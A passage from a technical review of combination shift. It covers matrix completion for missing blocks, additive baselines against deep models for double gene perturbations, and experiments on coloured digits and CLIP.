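*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) compared three patterns of gaps in simulated, noise-free tables. In the first, each cell was known with probability 0.35. In the second, the probability depended on the cell's value, as when people mostly review films they loved or hated. In the third, some cells had no chance of being known, as when everyone rates a core set of films and otherwise only their favourite genres. With random gaps, softImpute, a standard method, did about as well as the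 paper's own method, described below. When the probabilities depended on the values, softImpute and a second standard method had considerably larger errors, even with corrections for the uneven sampling. The new method also had the lowest average error on the third pattern, which is closest to combination shift, but its results varied more from trial to trial. Because the method's designers ran the simulations, the results are better evidence that the pattern of gaps matters than that this method is the best available.

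### Gradual spectral decay

Real tables rarely have exactly low rank. Any table is a sum of multiplicative tables, each of rank one, which the singular value decomposition orders from largest to smallest. Their sizes are the singular values. In a table of exact rank five, all singular values after the fifth are zero, whereas in a table of approximately low rank the later values shrink without reaching zero.

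Simchowitz and colleagues allow the $i$-th value in the top-left block, $\sigma_i$, to shrink as slowly as

$$\sigma_i \le C\, i^{-(1+\gamma)}$$

for some constant $C$ and a decay exponent $\gamma > 0$. If the values follow this limit exactly, the tenth is a hundredth of the first when $\gamma = 1$ and a ten-thousandth when $\gamma = 3$. When gaps are random, it is enough that the singular values have a finite sum, which this limit guarantees. Earlier results for missing blocks required an exactly low rank or a sharp drop from one value to the next, and typical high-dimensional data have neither.

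Small components are a problem because the formula for the missing block divides by them. For example, suppose a rank-one table has 0.1 in the top-left cell and 1 in the two neighbouring cells. The missing cell is 1 × 1 / 0.1 = 10. If a measurement error of 0.1 raises the top-left cell to 0.2, the prediction falls to 5. Leaving out the small components avoids this, but they may matter in the missing block, and if the components shrink gradually, there is no obvious cutoff.

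### Training once

The obvious procedure is to choose a rank $r$ and find the embeddings of that length with the lowest average squared error on the training data. For this single-stage procedure, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound on the error in use with two main parts. One comes from having limited data and shrinks as the number of examples grows. The other comes from the components that a rank-$r$ model leaves out, and under gradual decay it is proportional to

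$$r^{\,6 - 2\gamma}.$$

This part of the bound shrinks as $r$ grows only if $\gamma$ is above 3, meaning that the $i$-th singular value falls faster than $1/i^4$. Doubling the rank divides this part by four when $\gamma = 4$ but multiplies it by four when $\gamma = 2$. In the second case, the bound does not guarantee that a higher-rank model will do better.

The result also requires the learned embeddings to be well-conditioned, meaning that even their weakest direction in the top-left block must be reasonably strong compared with the $r$-th component of the true table. The researchers knew of no way to guarantee this except in a special case.

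They also give an example where single-stage training fails. Every cell of the true table is 1, so its rank is one, but the model represents each row and column with a list of two numbers. It could learn (1, 0) for every row and column in the first group and (1, 1) for every row and column in the second. The inner product is then 1 in the three seen blocks, which gives zero training error, but 2 in the missing block. The second coordinate is always zero in the top-left block, so the solution is not well-conditioned.

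### Training twice

The two-stage procedure removes such directions and then trains again. It also needs unlabelled pairs from the top-left block, so the user must know which values belong to the first groups.

1. **Train a model that is too large.** Fit embeddings of length $p$, much larger than the rank intended for the final model, to labelled examples from all three seen blocks. In the table of ones, take $p = 2$ and suppose that training finds the bad solution.

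2. **Measure each direction in the top-left block.** Draw unlabelled pairs from that block and compute the covariance matrices of the row embeddings and the column embeddings. In the example, the second coordinate is always zero here.

3. **Balance the embeddings and cut the weak directions.** Doubling every row embedding and halving every column embedding leaves the predictions unchanged, so the size of either one alone means little. The algorithm first rescales them so that their covariance matrices agree. It then keeps the largest number of directions, $\hat r$, that satisfies three conditions: $\hat r$ is at most a chosen limit $r_{\text{cut}}$, the last direction kept is stronger than a chosen threshold, and the next is weaker by at least a fraction $1/r_{\text{cut}}$. In the example, one direction remains.

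4. **Train a smaller model.** Fit new embeddings of length $\hat r$ to labelled examples from all three blocks. At the same time, penalise differences from the trimmed model's predictions on unlabelled pairs from the top-left block. In the example, an exact fit with one number per list must give every row the same number $c$ and every column $1/c$, so the prediction in the missing block is 1.

The cut in step 3 has to fall at a gap in strength between two components. If the two are almost equally strong, a small error can change which of them ranks higher, and the trimmed table may then be quite different. Older theorems measure the gap in absolute terms, so a drop from 0.010 to 0.005 counts as 0.005. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a version that depends on the relative gap, which is one half in this example, so it is possible to cut safely among small components.

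The trimming also explains why the guarantee improves. In single-stage training, the components that the model leaves out count as error in the top-left block, and the bound multiplies that error by powers of $r$. The large first model leaves out very little. After trimming, it is close to the best possible model of the smaller rank, so there is much less error to multiply. With enough data and suitable settings, the error in use is, with high probability, at most a constant times

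$$\varepsilon^2 + C^2\,(1 + \gamma^{-2})\; r_{\text{cut}}^{-2\gamma},$$

where more data can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired. The second term shrinks for any positive $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is only ½, doubling $r_{\text{cut}}$ still halves it.

These are theorems, and the paper has no experiments. They assume that training finds the embeddings with the lowest error, which is hard to ensure for a neural network. More fundamentally, they cover only one pattern of missing data and require the bilinear rule to hold in the missing block as well as the seen ones. The researchers leave other patterns as an open question.

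### Other patterns of missing cells

Agarwal and colleagues replace the fixed pattern with a condition on each missing cell. To predict the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, their method uses *anchor rows*, which are known in column $j$, and *anchor columns*, which are known in row $i$. Every cell where an anchor row crosses an anchor column must also be known. The method finds weights that combine the anchor rows to reproduce row $i$ in the anchor columns, then applies the same weights to the anchor rows in column $j$. This is how the weights −3 and 4 gave a yield of 9.

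The embedding of row $i$ must be a weighted sum of the anchor rows' embeddings. This requirement replaces the condition on the top-left block. Whether a cell is known may depend on its underlying value, but not on the noise in its measurement. Under these assumptions, the method can recover cells that had no chance of being known, even when the missing cells form an irregular pattern.

Filling in the missing block still requires enough overlap. Suppose the cells of the earlier grid of colours and digits held numbers instead of images. If the table has rank one, red as the anchor row and the digits 0 and 1 as anchor columns are enough to predict (green, 2). A table of rank two would generally need blue as an anchor row too. But column 0 is the only column where blue and green are both known, and one column cannot determine the two weights on red and blue.

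The method also assumes low rank, even in its 2026 version. Simchowitz and colleagues say that a 2021 version handled far more general patterns than their own method, but needed stronger assumptions that exclude gradual decay. The 2026 version's condition on the anchor rows concerns hidden embeddings, so one can't check it directly, although a poor fit in the anchor columns would be a warning.

*Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random* (2023) also covers general block patterns by estimating the missing cells one row or one column at a time. It bounds the largest error in any cell, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues bound the average error, which can be small even when the error in one cell is large.

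With three or more factors, the table becomes a *tensor*, an array with one axis per factor. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes prediction from any set of discrete variables as filling in a tensor. In one of its examples, the tensor has 10,000 axes with two positions each, and every possible input image is one cell. Almost all of the $2^{10{,}000}$ cells are necessarily missing, so predictions for them depend almost entirely on the assumption about structure.

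### Other rules

Some later theory applies the bilinear rule to something other than the expected label. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) predicts a whole distribution of robot actions, because there may be several good ways to reach a goal and their average may be a bad one. The model turns random noise into actions step by step, and the bilinear rule determines the direction of each step. The rule's two factors are a similar training example and the difference between that example and the new situation. A goal outside the training range can thus become a new pairing of a familiar example with a familiar difference. Jung and colleagues prove that the training error limits the error in the distribution of actions, again under assumptions about rank and coverage.

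Other work gives up the bilinear rule. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) assumes that effects add up in a hidden representation, even if they don't in the measurements. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, allow effects that do not add up at all. They consider training data in which only one factor is active at a time, as in the table of yields, and model the outcome as

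$$y = \sum_j s_j(x_j) + \sum_k \phi_k\big(\beta_k^\top x + h_k(\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $x_j$ is the amount of factor $j$, each $s_j$ is a separate effect, and each $\phi_k$ is a nonlinear function that creates an interaction. The noise $\varepsilon$ is inside $\phi_k$ rather than added at the end.

The prediction is possible because the noise $\varepsilon$ is added to the weighted sum $\beta_k^\top x$ before $\phi_k$ is applied. Suppose fertiliser and irrigation each contribute up to 1 to this sum. Fields with one treatment reach 1 at most, while fields with both can reach 2, and the shape of $\phi_k$ between 1 and 2 would normally be unknown. But noise pushes some single-treatment fields beyond 1, so the spread of their yields gives information about $\phi_k$ in that range. The researchers prove that this information can identify the whole model if the interaction part always rises, or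 always falls, as $\varepsilon$ increases.

In the table of yields, the spread could therefore help to choose between 5 and 6. Variation of about 10% in every cell (0.2 around a yield of 2 and 0.4 around a yield of 4) suggests multiplication with noise inside an exponential function. If yields vary by 0.2 in every cell, addition looks more likely. But this inference depends on where the noise enters, because an instrument with a 10% error would produce the first pattern even if the effects were additive.

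Šola and colleagues report that their method generalised to unseen combinations in simulations, drug combination screens and the tuning of machine-learning settings. Their neural networks do not enforce all the conditions of the theorems and usually include just one interaction term. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to check this number using data with one active factor at a time, and that tests on actual combinations are a better check.

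## Predicting the effect of two gene changes from single ones

Changing two genes in a cell at once can have effects that neither change has alone. Biologists can measure each change by itself and some of the pairs, but there are too many pairs to measure them all, so they want a model to predict the rest. Each gene is a factor with two values, normal and changed. A pair is a new combination if some training cells have the first gene changed and others have the second changed, but none has both.

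### The experiment

The standard test data come from *Exploring genetic interaction manifolds constructed from rich single-cell phenotypes* (Norman, Horlbeck and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used CRISPR activation, which makes a cell produce more RNA from a chosen gene, on K562 cells, a line descended from a human leukaemia. They sequenced the RNA in each cell to see how active all its other genes were, so the result of one gene change is a list of thousands of numbers. Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after a gene change, and researchers compare averages over groups of cells.

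About 10,000 genes are active in a human cell, and they form roughly 50 million pairs. Norman and colleagues sequenced a median of 273 cells per condition. Testing every pair at that rate would take more than 13 billion cells, and their experiment had about 110,000. Growth is much cheaper to measure. Horlbeck, Xu and colleagues (2018) had already perturbed 222,784 gene pairs in two cancer cell lines and measured cell growth. But a growth rate is a single number, and it can be the same for dying cells and cells maturing into another type.

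Norman and colleagues combined the two approaches. They measured growth for all 6,216 pairs of 112 genes, then chose 132 of those pairs, about 2%, for RNA sequencing.

### The additive baseline

The simplest prediction for a pair is the farmer's first rule, applied separately to every measured gene. If $y_\varnothing$ is a gene's average expression in unchanged cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its averages after each single change, the prediction for both changes is

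$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_\varnothing.$$

Expression is on a logarithmic scale here, so adding the effects means multiplying the changes in the amount of RNA. Take one measured gene, with invented numbers:

| Genes activated | Expression of the measured gene (log base 2, invented) |
|---|---|
| none | 3.0 |
| A | 4.0 |
| B | 3.5 |
| A and B | ? |

The prediction is 4.0 + 3.5 − 3.0 = 4.5. Activating A doubles the RNA, activating B raises it by about 41%, and the rule predicts that activating both raises it to 2.8 times its normal amount.

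An interaction is a departure from this sum. It is *synergistic* if the measured value is 5.2, because the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, and *buffering* if the value is 3.8, because the combined effect is smaller. A value of 2.6 would indicate an *opposite* interaction, because the two changes together lower the expression of a gene that each raises alone.

Buffering can occur when one change masks the other. Norman and colleagues described each pair's response as a weighted sum of the two single responses, with weights of 1 and 1 meaning exact addition. For the genes KLF1 and CEBPA, the best weights were 0.19 and 0.72, so cells with both changes looked mostly like cells with the CEBPA change alone. For PTPN12 and SNAI1, they were 0.60 and 0.57, because each change weakened the other's effect. CBL and CNN1 were strongly synergistic in the growth data, and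 activating both drove the cells towards becoming red blood cells. Their weights were 1.24 and 0.80, which total 2.04, close to the total of 2 for exact addition. A pair can evidently interact strongly in growth while its RNA response stays fairly close to a sum.

On average, the weighted sums explained 71% of the variance in expression. This suggests that a plain sum might be hard to outperform, but the researchers fitted the weights after measuring each pair, so the figure doesn't measure predictive accuracy.

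### The 2025 comparison

Gaudelet and colleagues proposed the additive rule as a baseline in *Season combinatorial intervention predictions with Salt & Peper* (2024), along with a neural network that learns a correction to it. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested the rule against seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), which learn general patterns of gene activity from large collections of cells before being adapted to a task. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of gene changes, so the researchers added a linear step that converts their output into expression values. The other two models were GEARS, which uses known relationships between genes, and CPA.

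The test used a processed version of Norman and colleagues' data, with 100 single changes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, and the researchers tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. The error was the distance between the predicted and measured expression of the 1,000 genes most active in unchanged cells,

$$L_2(\hat{y}, y) = \sqrt{\sum_{g} (\hat{y}_g - y_g)^2}.$$

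All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, even though they trained on 62 pairs and the baseline used none. The result was the same for other sets of genes, and when predictions were scored by their correlation with the measured changes.

The researchers ran the models with default settings where possible and limited fine-tuning to three days, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. They asked the models' developers to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the paper reports the original version. A larger limitation is that every pair came from one experiment on one cancer cell line. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that addition predicts these data well because the response to many pairs is mostly a near-linear sum of the single effects, which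 may not be true in other cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested the models on genes that nobody had changed in the training data. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that made the same prediction whichever gene was changed. This is not combination shift, because the value "changed" is new for such a gene, and the additive rule has no single effect to add.

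Some benchmarks include both new pairs of familiar genes and pairs with unfamiliar genes. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (2026) therefore sorts test pairs by whether training included single changes to both genes, one or neither. Only the first group tests combination shift alone. *DRIFT* (2026) reports one test on 32 pairs of familiar genes and another in which nine of the 26 conditions involve a gene absent from training.

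### Detecting interactions

The additive baseline predicts no interactions, so a deep model could have a larger average error and still be useful for finding them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this too. The data had 124,000 values, one for each of 1,000 measured genes in each of 124 pairs. They found interactions in 5,035 of these, or about 4%, using a threshold at which roughly one in twenty of the interactions found should be a false alarm. Buffering interactions made up 2.3% of all the values and synergistic ones 0.6%, and none were opposite. The remaining interactions were cases where the two single effects went in different directions. The share of interactions may be lower for pairs chosen at random, because Norman and colleagues had looked for pairs with strong interactions in growth.

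For each model, the researchers took the difference between its prediction and the additive one, and counted large differences as predicted interactions. They compared the models with a baseline that always predicts no change. In the invented example, this baseline predicts 3.0 where addition gives 4.5, and the difference counts as a strong buffering interaction. The same happens wherever the single effects add up to a large change, although the baseline has no information about how the two genes interact.

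None of the deep models was better than this baseline at finding interactions. They mostly predicted buffering, and their rare predictions of synergy were seldom right. The same two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the top predicted interactions. Both genes respond strongly to single changes, but most of the models predicted almost no response to paired changes. Some of the apparent interactions therefore arose only because the models failed to reproduce the single effects.

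### Disputes about the measures

Several researchers objected that the measures in such comparisons favour simple baselines. If every gene change stresses the cells in the same way, a model that always predicts the average changed cell will correlate well with each measured response, although it can't tell one change from another. If a change affects only a few genes, a model can get a low average error by predicting that little happens. In *Diversity by Design* (2025), Mejia, Miller and colleagues argue that these effects explain why predicting the mean often beats deep models. In *Systema* (2025), Viñas Torné and colleagues propose judging a prediction relative to the other gene changes instead of unchanged cells.

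The most direct reply came from Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025), largely the same team that wrote *Diversity by Design*. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, they tested whether each of 13 measures could separate a good prediction from an uninformative one on 14 datasets. On the measures that passed, deep models beat the mean, the no-change prediction and linear baselines. For pairs of gene changes, the models beat the additive baseline only "in some cases".

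This criticism weakens the comparison with the mean more than the comparison with the additive rule. The additive rule makes a different prediction for every pair, based on measurements of both genes, so it does not benefit from ignoring differences between pairs.

Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) respond in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that every measure has drawbacks. For example, scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out the genes that did not change, so it does not penalize a model for wrongly predicting changes in them. The paper describes the share of true interactions a model finds as both interpretable and relevant, and on that measure the deep models had done no better than predicting no change.

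An average can also hide cases where deep models help. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) examined nine datasets, with some tests that didn't involve unseen pairs, and found that simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and did poorly on about 30%. Where the baselines did poorly, deep models were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly.

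### Later models on unseen pairs

Three papers compare predictions from newer methods with the plain sum on pairs of familiar genes. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) tests eight methods on Norman and colleagues' data and on the Joung–Zhang dataset. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) and *scBIG++* (2026) each introduce a neural network. The test pairs and measures differ, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

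| Source | Model | Data and measure | Additive | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | ridge regression | Norman, error over all genes | 0.0142 | 0.0118 |
| Gao | ridge regression | Norman, error on the 20 most affected genes | 0.2121 | 0.2312 |
| Gao | ridge regression | Joung–Zhang, error over all genes | 0.0190 | 0.0187 |
| Gao | ridge regression | Joung–Zhang, error on the 20 most affected genes | 0.2832 | 0.2496 |
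| Bendidi and colleagues | OCCAM | Norman, average error | 0.01465 | 0.01225 |
| Bendidi and colleagues | OCCAM | Norman, correlation of changes (higher is better) | 0.8333 | 0.8526 |
| *scBIG++* | scBIG++ | Norman, error over 13 groups of related genes | 0.0508 | 0.0546 |

In Gao's tests, ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, had the lowest error over all genes. No neural network consistently beat the additive rule, and GEARS had a larger error over all genes than the additive rule in every comparison.

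OCCAM has the best claim to beating the sum with a neural network. It learns from single gene changes only, although its developers used 20 pairs to decide when to stop training. To predict a pair, it applies the first change to a cell's expression profile, treats the result as a new cell and applies the second change. It then repeats this in the other order and averages the two. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the learned single changes and $x$ is the starting profile,

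$$F_{AB}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F_B(F_A(x)) + F_A(F_B(x))\big].$$

This allows for interactions, because the effect of the second change can depend on what the first has done to the cell.

On 111 unseen pairs, OCCAM had a lower error than the sum of the measured single effects and a slightly higher correlation. But the sum was better at telling the pairs apart, and the two were almost equally good at identifying which genes had changed. Part of OCCAM's gain may come from smoothing out measurement noise, since the sum includes the noise in all three averages used to calculate it. On the 36 most additive pairs, OCCAM's error (0.01079) was lower than the difference between two halves of the measured cells (0.01104). Its advantage in correlation was twice as large on the 36 least additive pairs, which could mean that it has learned some interactions. But Bendidi and colleagues selected those pairs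 because they departed most from the sum, so the sum was bound to do badly on them.

scBIG++ shows how a model can predict particular interactions well without an overall advantage. Activating PTPN12 and UBASH3B together raised a score for red-blood-cell genes to 0.485. Addition predicted 0.277 and the model 0.466, and this pair was not in its training data. Over all 32 test pairs, though, its average error was larger than that of addition.

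A large gap between a model's prediction and the sum of the single-gene effects can be a sign that the prediction is wrong. Gao measured this gap for each GEARS prediction and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the error. Discarding the half of the predictions with the largest gaps reduced the average error by 38%. The size of the predicted change indicated error almost as well, so the gap may mostly reflect GEARS predicting changes that are too big. The gap was a much less reliable indicator for the 20 most affected genes, which are often the ones biologists care about.

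The interactions have some structure to learn. In both of Gao's datasets, four patterns across genes account for about half of the variation in the interactions. Norman and colleagues found similar regularity in growth, where groups of genes interact similarly with other genes, so the table of growth interactions has roughly low rank. They used matrix completion to predict the whole table from a random 10% of its entries and the RNA profiles of single changes. The predicted and measured scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5. The RNA data for pairs cover only about 2% of the same table, and each missing entry is a list of thousands of numbers.

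## Coloured digits with missing colour and digit pairs

In the gene experiments, a model predicts the outcome from the factors. An image classifier does the reverse. It takes an image and predicts one of the factors that produced it. Zhang and colleagues studied this task in the 2022 paper that named combination shift. They took the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and coloured each one red, yellow, green, blue or purple at random. Five colours and ten digits make 50 cells, with about 1,200 images in each. Each classifier trained on some of the cells and then had to name the digits in all the others, whose combinations it had not seen.

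The researchers chose the training cells in several ways:

- AXIS contains red digits of every kind and zeros in every colour, which is one full row and one full column of the grid. This leaves 14 cells for training and 36 for testing.
- STEP contains three digits in each colour, or 15 cells, so at least five of the ten digits occur in only one colour.
- Three random splits contain 25, 35 and 45 cells, with every colour and every digit present at least once.

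In AXIS, every training image that isn't red is a zero. A classifier can fit the training data perfectly with the rule "if the image is red, classify it by shape; otherwise, answer zero". This rule is wrong on every test image, because none is red and none is a zero. The 57% accuracy of ERM with 14 cells, mentioned earlier, comes from this split and suggests that the classifier relied on shape to some extent but not consistently.

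### Trying to remove the colour

Many methods for domain shift try to make a classifier *invariant* to the domain, which here means that its answer should not depend on colour. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them. CORAL penalises differences between colours in the statistics of the internal features of the classifier's network. DANN trains a second network to guess the colour from those features, and trains the classifier's network to make the guess fail. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal for every colour. Fish favours training steps that reduce the error on all colours at once.

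When colour and digit are strongly linked, a network trained with CORAL or DANN can't both match its features fully across colours and classify the training images well. In AXIS, about a tenth of the red images are zeros, but all the yellow ones are. If the network's features had the same distribution for both colours, it would answer "zero" for the same share $r$ of the images in each. Its error would be $1 - r$ on yellow images and at least $r - 0.1$ on red ones, and these add up to at least 0.9 whatever the value of $r$. Matching the features would not conflict with classifying well if every colour had the same mix of digits.

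The shortcut rule already satisfies IRM's condition. It makes no errors on the training images in any of the five colours, so no other classifier can do better on any colour. Fish has a similar weakness, because once a network has learned the shortcut, hardly any training error is left to reduce.

Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022), in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*, showed how such a shortcut affects a network's features. They trained ordinary networks on two different-looking collections of digit images. When both collections contained all digits equally often, the network placed images of the same digit close together across collections and was right 90.5% of the time. Images of the same digit still lined up when some digits were rarer than others, provided the same ones were rare in both collections. When each collection had its own common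 and rare digits, telling the collections apart became an easy way to reduce the training error, so the features split by collection and accuracy was at its lowest.

### Mixing images

Another approach alters the training images to weaken the link between colour and digit. Mixup averages two images and their labels, so a red seven and a green zero become a faint overlay with the label "half seven, half zero". The green part still comes from a zero, which may be why the method gives little protection against the shortcut. MixStyle instead mixes the overall statistics of two images' features, and these statistics carry much of an image's style. On coloured digits, this amounts to changing the colour and keeping the shape, so the classifier trains on sevens that are no longer red.

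The table gives the average accuracy on the missing cells over five runs. EDT is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | AXIS (14 cells seen) | STEP (15) | Random (25) | Random (35) | Random (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.7% | 47.1% | 91.1% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| IRM | 55.4% | 39.5% | 87.6% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| CORAL | 72.5% | 49.7% | 83.5% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| DANN | 82.3% | 45.0% | 91.8% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
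| Fish | 69.1% | 45.2% | 79.9% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Mixup | 63.6% | 36.3% | 92.6% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| MixStyle | 97.1% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| EDT | 97.6% | 98.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

With 45 cells, the choice of method made little difference. With 14 or 15 cells, only MixStyle and EDT did well on both splits. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains from invariance methods as often marginal, which slightly understates DANN's gain on AXIS, where its average was 26 points above that of ERM. But DANN's results on AXIS had a standard deviation of 13 points, and on STEP it did no better than ERM. With 25 random cells, CORAL and Fish did clearly worse on average than ERM.

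### Learning to change one factor

MixStyle works here because its hand-designed change suits colour. Equivariant disentangled transformation (EDT) is meant to learn suitable changes from the data instead.

*Equivariance* means that when the input changes in a certain way, the output changes in a corresponding way. If $\alpha$ is a change to the image $x$, $a$ is the corresponding change to the label, and $f$ is the classifier, then

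$$f(\alpha(x)) = a(f(x)).$$

Invariance is the special case in which $a$ does not change the label. A digit classifier should be invariant to changes in colour, but its answer should change when the digit changes from two to three. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods based on invariance use only half of this structure.

EDT has four parts, which the researchers can train together or in turn. Below, $d$ measures how different two sets of images are.

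1. Learn each change from two training cells that differ in one factor. In AXIS, red zeros and green zeros can teach a network $\alpha$ to turn red into green. The two cells don't need to contain the same handwritten zero in both colours, because $d$ compares whole sets of images. A second network tries to distinguish the altered red zeros from real green ones, and $\alpha$ trains until it can't. With $x$ for the red zeros and $x'$ for the green ones, the penalty is $d(\alpha(x), x')$.

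2. Require repeated changes to compose. Turning red into green and then green into blue should give the same result as turning red into blue directly. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two steps and $\alpha_{12}$ is the direct change, the penalty is $d(\alpha_2(\alpha_1(x)), \alpha_{12}(x))$. One case of this is a change followed by its reverse, which should restore the original image.

3. Require changes to different factors to commute, so that their order doesn't matter. A red zero can become a green seven by way of a green zero or a red seven. With $\alpha_c$ for the colour change and $\alpha_d$ for the digit change, the penalty is $d(\alpha_d(\alpha_c(x)), \alpha_c(\alpha_d(x)))$. AXIS has no green sevens for training, but this penalty still constrains the images that the networks produce for that cell.

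4. Train the classifier on the original and altered images. A penalty applies if its answer changes when only the colour does, or fails to change correctly when the digit does.

Composition also means that some factors need very few learned changes. If a network can move an object one step to the right, repeating the change moves it any distance. An earlier definition of disentanglement required every change to have a reverse, but the researchers drop this requirement. It would be awkward for size, for example, because enlarging the largest object would have to produce the smallest one to complete a cycle.

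The reverse-change condition alone is too weak when there are several factors. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with CycleGAN, an earlier method that learns to translate between two sets of images and back. They used it to turn a red floor orange in computer-generated scenes. The floor turned orange, but the wall and the object changed colour too, whereas EDT changed only the floor. CycleGAN's reverse step then undid all the changes, so the restored images looked almost identical to the originals and met the condition despite the unwanted changes.

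### Shapes that vary in several ways

On AXIS, EDT leads MixStyle by half a percentage point, which is well within the variation between runs. Coloured digits are therefore weak evidence that learning the changes is worthwhile. A second test used dSprites, a collection of images that each show a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shapes also vary in size, angle and position. The researchers restricted the angles to a quarter turn, because a square looks the same after one. This left 184,320 combinations, and they used 830 of them, or about 0.5%, to learn the changes. They chose these by starting with a random image and changing one factor at a time.

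The table shows the share of shapes that each model got wrong and, for the other factors, the mean squared error multiplied by 100.

| Method | Shape | Size | Angle | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.8% | 3.76 | 13.13 | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| MixStyle | 59.9% | 6.73 | 13.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EDT without steps 2 and 3 | 14.4% | 1.30 | 2.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Full EDT | 4.6% | 0.59 | 2.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

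Guessing among three equally common shapes would be wrong 67% of the time, so ERM and MixStyle barely recognised shapes. Changing an image's style does not change the object's shape or rotate it. MixStyle reduced the position errors to about a tenth of ERM's, although Zhang and colleagues say that it brought no significant gain here. It made the size errors worse. Composition and commutation cut the shape error by two thirds, from 14.4% to 4.6%, but made little difference for angle.

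### What the method depends on

A learned change has to work in cells where it had no examples. In AXIS, the change from red to green is trained on zeros and must then recolour sevens. A network that turned every red image into a green zero would satisfy step 1 perfectly. Step 2 can rule this out, because the red seven could not be recovered from a green zero. But steps 2 and 3 penalise only inconsistency between the changes, so they can miss changes that are consistent but wrong. If the real process mirrored green twos, as in the earlier example, EDT could produce ordinary green twos and still satisfy every condition.

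Recolouring a digit is easy to learn because the operation is the same at every pixel, whatever the shape. Other changes were harder to learn even on dSprites, where networks that altered the size or angle sometimes distorted the shape. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any single type of network can learn every kind of change. They also assume that each change can apply to every image, which they acknowledge may be false in more complex settings.

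The method needs each training image to be labelled with its colour as well as its digit. The researchers already had the colour labels because they had added the colours themselves, but with photographs someone has to decide what the factors are and annotate them. If colour is already known to be irrelevant, converting the images to black and white before training is a much simpler remedy. The experiment is informative about methods that are not given this solution, but it can't show how they would handle a factor that is harder to separate from the object.

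### Missing pairs in photographs and drawings

More recent work tests missing pairs on realistic images, where the domain might be a drawing style or a camera's location. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, built the CG-Bench benchmarks from four existing image collections. They started with networks already trained on many other images, including CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. Their method first trains two linear classifiers, one for the object and one for the domain, and keeps them at right angles to each other. It then freezes both classifiers and adjusts the network to fit them, so that each image's features become the sum of an object part and a domain part. The researchers prove this result for training images under simplifying assumptions, but caution that it may not hold for images from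 missing pairs.

On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles, ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP gave 94.3% accuracy on seen pairs and 51.0% on missing ones. The new method raised accuracy on missing pairs to 54.3%. Averaging the fine-tuned network's parameters with those of the original CLIP raised it further, to 56.9%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary fine-tuning with the same averaging. The method was not very sensitive to missing domain labels. It still reached 53.4% when only a tenth of the images had them, and 52.0% when CLIP predicted all of them.

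Most of the gap between seen and missing pairs on this benchmark probably exists because the missing pairs were harder, not because of combination shift. Before any training on Office-Home, CLIP was already right on 89.2% of images from the seen pairs but only 50.3% from the missing ones. For DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles, Wang and colleagues held out the 20% of pairs on which CLIP did worst before training on DomainNet. Training on DomainNet then raised accuracy from 61.7% to 82.0% on the seen pairs, but only from 6.6% to 7.5% on the missing pairs. This suggests that little of what the network learned carried over to the missing pairs, although a fair test would need missing pairs of ordinary difficulty.

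Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, avoided this problem by keeping the test images fixed and varying the training data. They trained CLIP models from scratch on natural images of all the classes plus different sets of images from DomainNet and other sources, then tested them on sketches of certain classes.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
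|---|---|
| nothing | 19.5% |
| four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| four other styles, and sketches of other classes that are possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| four other styles, and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| four other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

The missing pairs lowered accuracy by about 16 points, from 44.3% to 28.1%, and here the difficulty of the images can't be the reason. The model even did slightly better with no sketches than with sketches of the wrong classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched, the same shortcut as "green means zero". Accuracy rose to 36.9% when they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes outside the list of answers, which fits their explanation. But the replacements came from a different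 collection, so other differences may have contributed.

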